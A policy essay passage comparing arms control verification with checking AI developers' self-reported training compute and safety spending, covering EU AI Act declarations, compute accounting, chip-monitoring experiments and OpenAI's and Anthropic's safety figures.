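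In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The later proposal allowed inspectors into only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two sides then reached an agreement.

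The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

Their evidence on the missile talks also suggests that Soviet leaders came to believe their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, not because inspections would weaken the country. If the leaders were right, earlier refusals were less about security than the generals claimed, and politics in Moscow may have mattered as much as the sensor. Iraq is a difficult case too, because it cooperated with nuclear inspectors in 2003 and was still invaded. Coe and Vaynman argue that only permanent and highly intrusive inspections would have satisfied Washington, but nobody can test that claim now.

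Governments may also refuse a deal because they expect to win the arms race. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, as one of three aims states pursue in negotiations. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government seeking superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But the weaker side would have to concede in talks what it expected to lose in a race, and it may prefer to risk the race.

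Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the prior question of whether adversaries are ready to negotiate at all. New START is evidence that this question matters. The United States and Russia had agreed on inspection procedures and used them for years, yet they let the treaty expire without a successor.

### Weapons that resemble civilian equipment

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the conflict between transparency and security worst. They look at how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

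| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian equipment | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, at first without inspectors | Warships and tanks: limits with no inspectors or with restricted visits |
| Hard to tell from civilian equipment | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft since 1970: almost no agreements |

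They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The most detailed example of the theory is anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but could not work out how to show that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites. Talks failed again between 1987 and 1989, while the same two governments were agreeing to let inspectors into missile bases. This is good evidence for the theory, because relations between the two governments cannot explain why one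 set of talks succeeded and the other failed.

Nuclear inspections were easier to accept. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's reactors, but they raised no concern about military secrets elsewhere. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The classification depends on how broadly one defines a technology. Nuclear technology looks manageable because inspectors mostly track uranium and plutonium. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on turning that material into weapons would be much harder to check, because the work is small, quick and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. A limit can therefore become workable if inspectors count something different. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that states will be unable to agree limits on military artificial intelligence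 calls for the same caution. They argue that outsiders could distinguish military from civilian systems only by examining their inner workings, which governments would not allow. This argument concerns software and does not rule out counting the machines that run it. They suggest that states restrict what others do with such technologies instead of what they possess, but a violation would then be discovered only after the damage.

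Their list covers weapons, but military spending would be hard to verify, for two reasons. A payment for lorries looks the same whether the army or the post office will drive them, and an inspector who could follow every payment would learn what else the army was buying. This may be one reason governments have never sent inspectors to check budget declarations, though they have agreed on several forms for making them.

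### The case for reporting without checks

If governments will not admit inspectors, an unverified figure is often the only one available. Reporting is a small burden, and a government can leave out what would endanger it, so it does not face the choice Britain faced in 1932. Other governments can then ask about a specific entry, which is how South Africa came to correct its figure for combat aircraft sent to Cameroon. Published figures can also give later negotiators a starting point, as the Warsaw Pact's detailed figures of January 1989 may have done for the treaty on conventional forces.

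Reporting burdens open countries more than closed ones, however. In a country with a free press and an inquisitive parliament, someone may notice if the government leaves out a fund or a depot, while a closed government can write almost anything. Readers may also trust the figures too much. According to the introductory pages of Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), she shows that Americans have for a century expected other parties to honour agreements that benefit everyone, and that this has repeatedly hurt the United States.

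The lack of verification is a stronger reason for governments to be cautious in using declared figures than for them not to collect the figures. A government that keeps its satellites and analysts, and treats each declaration as a claim still to be tested, loses little by receiving it. The risk becomes serious when a government reduces its own forces in exchange for another state's unverified number, as the Soviet proposal of 1973 would have required Western governments to do.

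## Self-reported computing power for AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also declare figures to governments, mainly training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it does well on a large set of examples. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers use the count as a rough guide to how capable a model will be, partly because a company can estimate it before training starts.

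### What developers must declare

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing a "systemic risk", unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the developer's duties for such a model, which include testing it, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft.

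The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to declare training compute. A developer should estimate the total before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer calculated it. Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

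A company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, although an error of 30 per cent would put the true total at 11.7 × 10^24, above the threshold. It is supposed to monitor its usage and notify the Commission if it later passes the threshold. Until then, the Commission cannot distinguish it from a company that has already passed the threshold and not reported it. Technical documentation partly fills this gap, because the European Union's Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including most of those below the threshold, to record the compute, training time and energy used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, can ask to see the record.

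The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets it appoint experts to evaluate a model. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The regulation's list of examples does not include a visit to the data centre where the company trained the model.

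*Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the maximum fine would deter only lies worth less than about €67 million to it. But a leading developer would gain little by claiming that its best model was below the threshold, because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

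The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. It mentions no request about compute. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the Office has also opened a whistleblower channel. An engineer who saw the training logs could tell the Office more about a compute figure than it would learn from another company letter.

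In the United States, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, but does not require them to declare how many operations they used. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. In both states, as in the EU, the company first judges from its own records whether it is covered.

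### Which operations count

Two honest companies can run the same calculations and declare different totals if they count different things. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines list several exceptions.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the model's abilities and safety |
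| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training the models that the company merged into this one | Training a parent model whose outputs this one learned from |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

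The last exception can make a large difference. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter to produce its prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The guidelines therefore give this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Chips often lack the memory to store every intermediate result between the forward and backward passes of training, so engineers discard some and calculate them again. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. A company that declares 10^25 FLOP without counting this repeated work has actually performed 1.33 × 10^25. If it also spent 0.17 × 10^25 on tests and failed experiments, its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who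 measured everything the chips did would find 50% more computation than the company declared, even though it had followed the rules.

The guidelines also count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. An outsider who knows exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can still misjudge the total number of operations by a factor of two.

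These differences are about definitions, as with the Soviet Union's naval tanks, so more inspectors would not settle them. If declarations listed the repeated operations, the precision and the excluded experiments separately, readers could convert between totals. The Commission asks companies to document their assumptions, which may be enough if its staff read them closely.

### Two estimates from the same records

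The guidelines offer another way to calculate training compute, based on the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the maximum number of operations a chip could perform per second, and U its utilisation, the average share of that maximum it achieved. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a 2025 report for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues list agreement between the hardware and parameter calculations as a possible way to verify a declaration.

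A developer might declare 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which matches the parameter formula. If it also reports using 20,000 chips for 70 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware formula gives the same total. If the logs show 100 days instead, the hardware total rises to 6.9 × 10^25. Breakdowns may have reduced average utilisation to 28 per cent, or the company may have trained something it did not count. The Commission could not tell which from the totals alone, but it would know to ask about the difference.

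Agreement would prove less, because both sets of figures come from the company. An evaluator can confirm the number of parameters from the weights and source code, but the model's size doesn't show whether it was trained on 10 trillion tokens or 20 trillion. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula needs the number in use, which an evaluator can work out from the design. To check the tokens and the chip time, the Commission would have to ask for data records and logs, preferably along with electricity bills or a cloud company's invoices for renting the chips. To falsify the bills or invoices, the developer would have to deceive the business that issued them or enlist its help.

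### Estimates from outside

Outsiders without access to a developer's logs, such as the research group Epoch AI, have to infer computing power from published details of a model, chip sales, and satellite images of data centres and their power supply. The images may show how much cooling equipment a site has, which indicates roughly how much power its chips can draw. But that power capacity sets only an upper limit on how much computing the site does.

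The table uses a hypothetical case in which outsiders know that a site supplies 150 megawatts to its chips and cooling. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, including cooling | 2 kilowatts | 1.2 kilowatts |
| Chips at the site | 75,000 | 125,000 |
| Share of them used for this training run | 50% | 100% |
| Length of the run | 60 days | 120 days |
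| Utilisation | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The high estimate is eleven times the low one. The true uncertainty would usually be smaller, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Even so, the outsiders could be confident that the run had passed the EU's threshold, but not California's. Like estimates of Chinese military spending, the result is too rough to enforce a limit near the true figure.

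An estimate of training compute can depend heavily on one assumption. In one of its examples, the Commission estimated that an image-generating model had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, the threshold at which a model is normally classed as general-purpose. It multiplied 200,000 published chip-hours by the chip's speed and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the estimate would have been 0.65 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold.

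### Counting chips and accounting for their time

AI chips are easier to count than soldiers or military spending. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A verifier could compare the maker's deliveries with the buyers' declared holdings, much as readers of the UN's arms register compare exports with imports, and then visit the data centres.

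In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose ways the United States and China might check each other's compliance with such agreements. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. This could begin at once if governments allowed the visits. Later, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so it would need strong protection against attempts to extract the key.

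Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because companies are learning to train one model across many sites. A verifier might have to monitor even centres with about 5,000 chips. Even with a perfect count, the verifier would not know what the chips had computed.

Running at full speed for 90 days, 100,000 chips with a maximum of 10^15 operations per second each would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation they would perform 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50 per cent 3.9 × 10^26. Both totals are far above the EU's threshold, so the developer would have to notify if this was a single training run. But the two totals differ by 1.6 × 10^26, over fifteen times the threshold, so an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not rule out that the company had also trained several other large models.

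"Compute accounting" tries to narrow this gap by comparing the work a company declares with the time its chips had available. Like the material balance for plutonium, it looks for what is left over:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − declared idle time

The 100,000 chips can provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the company declares 140 million for training one model, 50 million for answering customers, 15 million for research, and 8 million for idle time and repairs. That leaves 3 million chip-hours, which could produce 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. This is less than half the EU's threshold, so the accounts seem to rule out training another model that reaches it.

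The conclusion depends on the declared entries being accurate. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of the total. If the declared work took 5 per cent less time than the company entered, about 10 million more chip-hours would be unaccounted for. Together with the 3 million left over, they could produce 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to check on the same chips, because a run that large would take nearly a third of their time.

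### Proposed verification systems

To check a developer's account of its computing, a verifier has to examine the work itself. Shavit (2023), in *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring*, argued that governments could check compliance with rules on large training runs because those runs need so many specialised chips. One of the main methods is partial re-running. The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data. The verifier picks a few stretches of training at random, repeats each from the saved copy at its start, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. As with visits to declared depots, a sample can expose large discrepancies more reliably than small ones.

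The verifier needs computers for this work, but developers will not send their models to a rival government's machines. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which they call "a tall order".

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two questions, which match correctness and completeness. The first is whether the declared uses of chips are true and within the rules. The second is whether there are undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification for operations that involve thousands of chips over several months.

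| Layer | What it needs | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips, which record what each chip does | Chips whose design and manufacture both sides trust | Some versions are common, but owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted, and trusted computers to analyse the data | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but have not solved the analysis |
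| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, and trusted computers to re-run declared work | Engineers still have to solve technical problems and build the equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels and protection for staff | Could start soon, but success depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Access to the people who did the work | Familiar from arms control, but staff may be able to lie undetected |
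| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and access to computer networks | Already exists, but other governments may be unable to check its findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each complete layer could verify compliance by itself, so the others would serve as backups if one failed. They describe the layers as "largely independent", but the taps and sensors are less so because both would probably rely on trusted computers that engineers have yet to build. The three layers that depend on people could give some assurance sooner, but nobody can predict when an insider will come forward, as was true of the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes.

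Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of their methods need years of development. They are hopeful mainly because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector in the building can count chips and monitor what enters and leaves without a new kind of processor.

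Their most practical suggestion is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger stream of data that thousands of chips exchange while training a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The method suits data centres that serve customers but not those permitted to train models, and someone would still have to guard the cables.

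### Experiments with declared work in 2026

Scher and Thiergart doubted that a verifier could tell what a chip was doing from its power use alone. They thought it might work if the verifier first had temporary access to the developer's code and could record the power use of the declared work. Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The sensor does not reveal the model's parameters or the text the model processes.

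The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of this work, with no examples of training, and set it to flag anything that looked different. When applied to the current in five-second windows, the model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training he had disguised.

He also ran it as a continuous monitor, with an alarm that sounded when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically about three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

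That is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, too many for a verifier to investigate individually. A verifier could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together, but Kimpson did not test this. He also did not test an operator who kept adapting to the monitor, and his model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single event.

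The method depends heavily on the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But if the recording includes training, the monitor can miss later training without raising any false alarms. The verifier therefore has to establish what the chip is doing during the recording, just as treaty inspectors had to check the first list of weapons.

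Kimpson compares his results with two studies that taught a program to recognise AI training from labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp classified recordings of electrical current with 97 per cent accuracy, even for families of models that were not in the examples. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent on nine types of chip, using the chips' internal measurements. In both studies, detection fell when the examples did not include certain kinds of disguised training, in one case to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98 per cent with an additional test.

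These experiments can help a verifier enforce a rule against training at a particular site, or check how many chip-hours a company used for training. None of them measures how many operations a chip performs, so a developer with permission to train could still report the wrong utilisation.

Other researchers want to check the calculation directly without showing anyone the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. During training, the developer records hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the underlying data. Later, a protected area of a processor loads one block of the model and confirms that the parameters match the recorded codes. It then repeats a few steps and compares the new output, ŷ, with the recorded output, y. The block fails if:

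‖ŷ − y‖ ÷ ‖y‖ > τ

The block fails if the relative difference exceeds a small tolerance, τ, which is needed because different computers round numbers slightly differently. The verifier learns whether the block passed, but the parameters stay inside the protected area. A pass is strong evidence that the developer carried out the recorded steps, if the protected area is secure. It gives no evidence about runs that the developer never recorded.

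*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is about checking a model already in use. A company might declare one model to a regulator and serve another to the public. Two models that give substantially different answers should also differ in their internal calculations, so the method tests those calculations for signs of a substitute. In another version, two servers run the same model. If they disagree, a referee can repeatedly narrow down where their calculations first differ, then check that step. Halving the range each time would take about 30 rounds for a billion steps. This version works only if at least one server is honest. Neither version covers training, so neither can confirm a declared training total.

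These methods reduce the conflict between transparency and security because a verifier can learn one fact without seeing everything else. Some conflict remains because both sides still have to trust the chip, sensor or protected area that reports the fact.

### How far the comparison with arms holds

AI chips, like tanks, are physical objects that inspectors can count. A few factories make them, and a large group of chips needs a building and a power supply that satellites can photograph. A treaty on AI chips could use the lists, notifications and visits that worked for conventional weapons in Europe.

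Inspectors who arrive at a military base with 36 hours' notice can still find most of its tanks, and the tanks' function doesn't change after the inspectors leave. In a data centre, the same visit would confirm the number of chips but not how they were used the previous week. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Switching between the two takes minutes and doesn't require moving any equipment.

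A reprocessing plant is a closer parallel, because inspectors there also have to reconstruct past activity. In North Korea, however, they could date plutonium from residues left years earlier. The traces of a calculation are logs, saved models and electricity records, most of which belong to the company, and the chip itself keeps no comparable residue. Verifiers therefore have to monitor the chips while they run, or make sure that the company keeps records it cannot later alter.

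The meaning of a reported compute figure also changes faster than that of a weapons figure. Better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less compute, so a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in a few years may be more capable than one trained with more than that today. The Commission can adjust the threshold as algorithms improve, but lowering it would make the accounting harder, because a smaller forbidden run is harder to detect among the permitted work on the same chips.

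## Self-reported spending on AI safety

AI developers also publish figures for the staff, money or compute they devote to making their models safe. Every developer would like these figures to look large, including one near a legal threshold that may want its training compute to look small. The best-known example is a promise by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

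In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 people left after both its leaders resigned. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team had a share of the company's quarterly compute budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

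His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. All six knew the same team, so their accounts were not independent. But one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, had complained publicly that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and the sources disagreed about when the shortage began, which makes it less likely that they had rehearsed their story. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

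In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. In their letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, they requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. Because it answered yes, it did not have to give a current figure. It added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

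The announcement partly supports this reply, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also wrote that the new work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts that existing work towards the 20 per cent, it has widened the definition.

The words "secured to date" matter even more because they tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, while its total kept growing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to spread the amount over the four years, and suggested several possibilities. The table compares them, assuming that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and that the total tripled every year.

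| Reading of the promise | Year 1 (total 100) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | All four years (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's total | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

If a total of 100 units triples every year, a fixed 20 units falls from 20 per cent of the total to about 2 per cent after two years. That growth rate is realistic, since the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, though OpenAI's capacity may have grown faster or slower.

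OpenAI never promised what the first row describes, but many people read the promise that way. A 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety said the team had 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute, and the senators asked about 20 per cent of "its computing resources". Under that reading, safety research would get forty times as much compute over four years as under either of the last two rows.

On the last reading, OpenAI could devote almost no compute to the problem until July 2026 and still fulfil its promise by July 2027. Kahn's sources and the company's reply can therefore both be right. There is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise as written.

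### What developers have reported since

Outsiders can track safety staff more easily than compute, because researchers can be identified by name and often announce when they leave. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (August 2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person, had left. But a count of departures does not show how many people the company hired or moved into the same work.

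Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reported that some researchers had switched from training models to safeguards and security, and that product teams had paused most new features.

This was a temporary move within an effort that began in April. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer, so the number was mostly out of date when Anthropic published it. If each engineer spent three months on the effort, the total was about 38 person-years, a large commitment but much less than 150 permanent posts. Some of the work was ordinary engineering, since customers want a reliable service whether or not the model is safe.

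Outsiders could not confirm the figure of 150. An engineer who changes projects for three months rarely changes job title, so public career profiles would not show the move. Former employees might remember how many colleagues moved, and Anthropic would have records of who worked on what.

In September, Anthropic gave a more informative figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13–20 July, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was about 12 per cent. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists what the company counted as safety: alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability (studying how models reach their answers) and tests of the models.

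If the agents' work is part of the research total, the two percentages imply that this work did not use much more than half of the compute. If it had, the overall share would be above 6 per cent even if people did no safety research. The percentages cannot show whether July was a typical month. A company that publishes figures for only one week, after the event, could choose a favourable one, which it could not do if it reported every week.

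*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) also gets the denominator wrong. It describes the 6 to 12 per cent as a share of Anthropic's computing resources, but the figure was a share of research compute, which excludes the chips used to serve customers.

### What counts as safety work

Suppose a developer has a research budget of 100 and spends 4 on work that serves only safety and 20 on work that serves both safety and the product. The mixed work might include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. This can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes the chatbot more useful to customers.

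The developer could declare that 4 per cent of its budget goes to safety if it excludes the mixed work, 24 per cent if it includes all of it, or 14 per cent if it counts half. An auditor could trace every payment and find nothing false in any of these figures. The developer could also report six times as much safety spending as the year before by changing its counting rule, even if its researchers were doing the same work.

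According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute as capability when it served safety and capability equally. If the mixed work in the example above served both aims equally, Anthropic would report 4 per cent, while a rival with a broader rule could report 24. Comparing the two figures would be the same mistake as comparing a defence budget that includes pensions with one that excludes them.

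The share of compute that a company reports spending on safety also depends on the total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might declare its compute: 64 per cent for research on capabilities, 4 per cent for other research such as safety, 19 per cent for serving customers, and 4 per cent for classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for misuse. Most of the rest is idle. If all the other research is on safety, its share is 4 per cent of the company's compute or 6 per cent of its research compute. Counting the classifiers as safety raises the first figure to 8 per cent.

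In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that companies could not easily evade by relabelling their work. They want to limit how much compute goes into making AI more capable. Such a limit, like a safety target, would give companies a reason to call their research safety research. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities research pass as safety, and they accept that the boundary will stay fuzzy. Their approach suits a limit on capabilities research, but it would understate safety effort because it would exclude much useful work that serves both safety and capabilities.

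### The proposal to spend a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The main reason it gave was that nobody yet knew how to make very capable systems reliably safe, while spending on capabilities was growing quickly. It cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

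A binding minimum would make the definition matter much more. The developer in the example could already claim 24 per cent under a broad rule, so it would need to relabel only another 9 or 10 units to reach a third. A developer that counted narrowly would need 29 more. The minimum would therefore be harder to meet for developers that count narrowly, unless everyone had to use the same definition.

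Safety teams may also be unable to use the money well right away. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Requiring a third of a company's staff to work on safety is therefore quite different from requiring a third of its compute, and a company that had to meet the compute requirement might run large experiments of little value. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and training more takes years.

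A company can also raise the share by cutting everything else. In Larsen and Dean's second example, capability research falls from 64 per cent of all compute to 19, and other research rises from 4 per cent to 11. Other research then makes up 37 per cent of research compute, above the proposed third. Without the cut in capability research, the same increase would have brought it to only 15 per cent. Larsen and Dean want this cut because they hope to slow AI development. Someone who mainly wanted more safety research would learn more from the amount of compute spent on it than from its share.

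These objections suggest that a third works better as a target for public comparison than as a legal minimum, at least until companies and auditors agree on what counts as safety spending. They do not show that developers now spend enough.

### What an auditor could check

Auditing safety spending is easier in one way than searching a country for undeclared tanks, because a company wants credit for all its safety work and so has reason to declare everything that supports its claim. An auditor can pick an entry and ask to see the researchers, computing jobs and results behind it.

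The declared total may be incomplete, which would inflate the share spent on safety. If a company spends 6 units on safety and 94 on other research, leaving 25 of the 94 out of the total raises its declared share from 6 to 8 per cent. Auditors would have to compare the total with invoices for chips and cloud services, and use compute accounting to look for missing work. Outsiders can also check the total roughly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates the compute each of five leading developers uses, including chips they rent. These estimates could reveal a total that was far too low, but not how a company divided its total between safety and other work.

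Payroll records show who belonged to a safety team and what they cost, but not how someone who worked on both safety and the product divided their time between them. An auditor would need time records or interviews to find that out, and many of the answers would be estimates.

Records of the jobs run on a company's computing cluster could give more detail. The supplements to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) propose that companies log each job with its user, type of chip, running time, model and data. If a tenth of the jobs labelled as safety were really product work, an auditor who checked 30 of them at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one mislabelled job. To estimate how much the mislabelling changed the total, the auditor would also have to examine the largest jobs closely, since a few of them can use most of the compute.

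Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, the method could detect a large shift away from capability research, but it would be too coarse to verify the safety share in their first example, which is only 4 per cent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also proposes outside auditors, ideally with government support, and says the main way to evade them is to use compute that nobody effectively monitors.

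A published rule for dividing mixed costs would help with all of this. An auditor could then check whether the company had followed its own rule, without first having to settle what counts as safety. The United Nations paper of 2010 similarly recommended that states attach explanations to their military spending figures. If the company changed its rule, it could report one year under both versions so that readers could see how much the new rule had altered the figures. The company also needs adequate records, because an organisation can publish its problems openly and still be unable to prove what it has, as the US Defense Department's failed audits show.

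### Whether present audits cover spending

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. It does not require them to hire an auditor or publish what they spend on safety. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, which might cover an invented safety budget. It would be much harder to prove that a developer's broad definition of safety spending was misleading.

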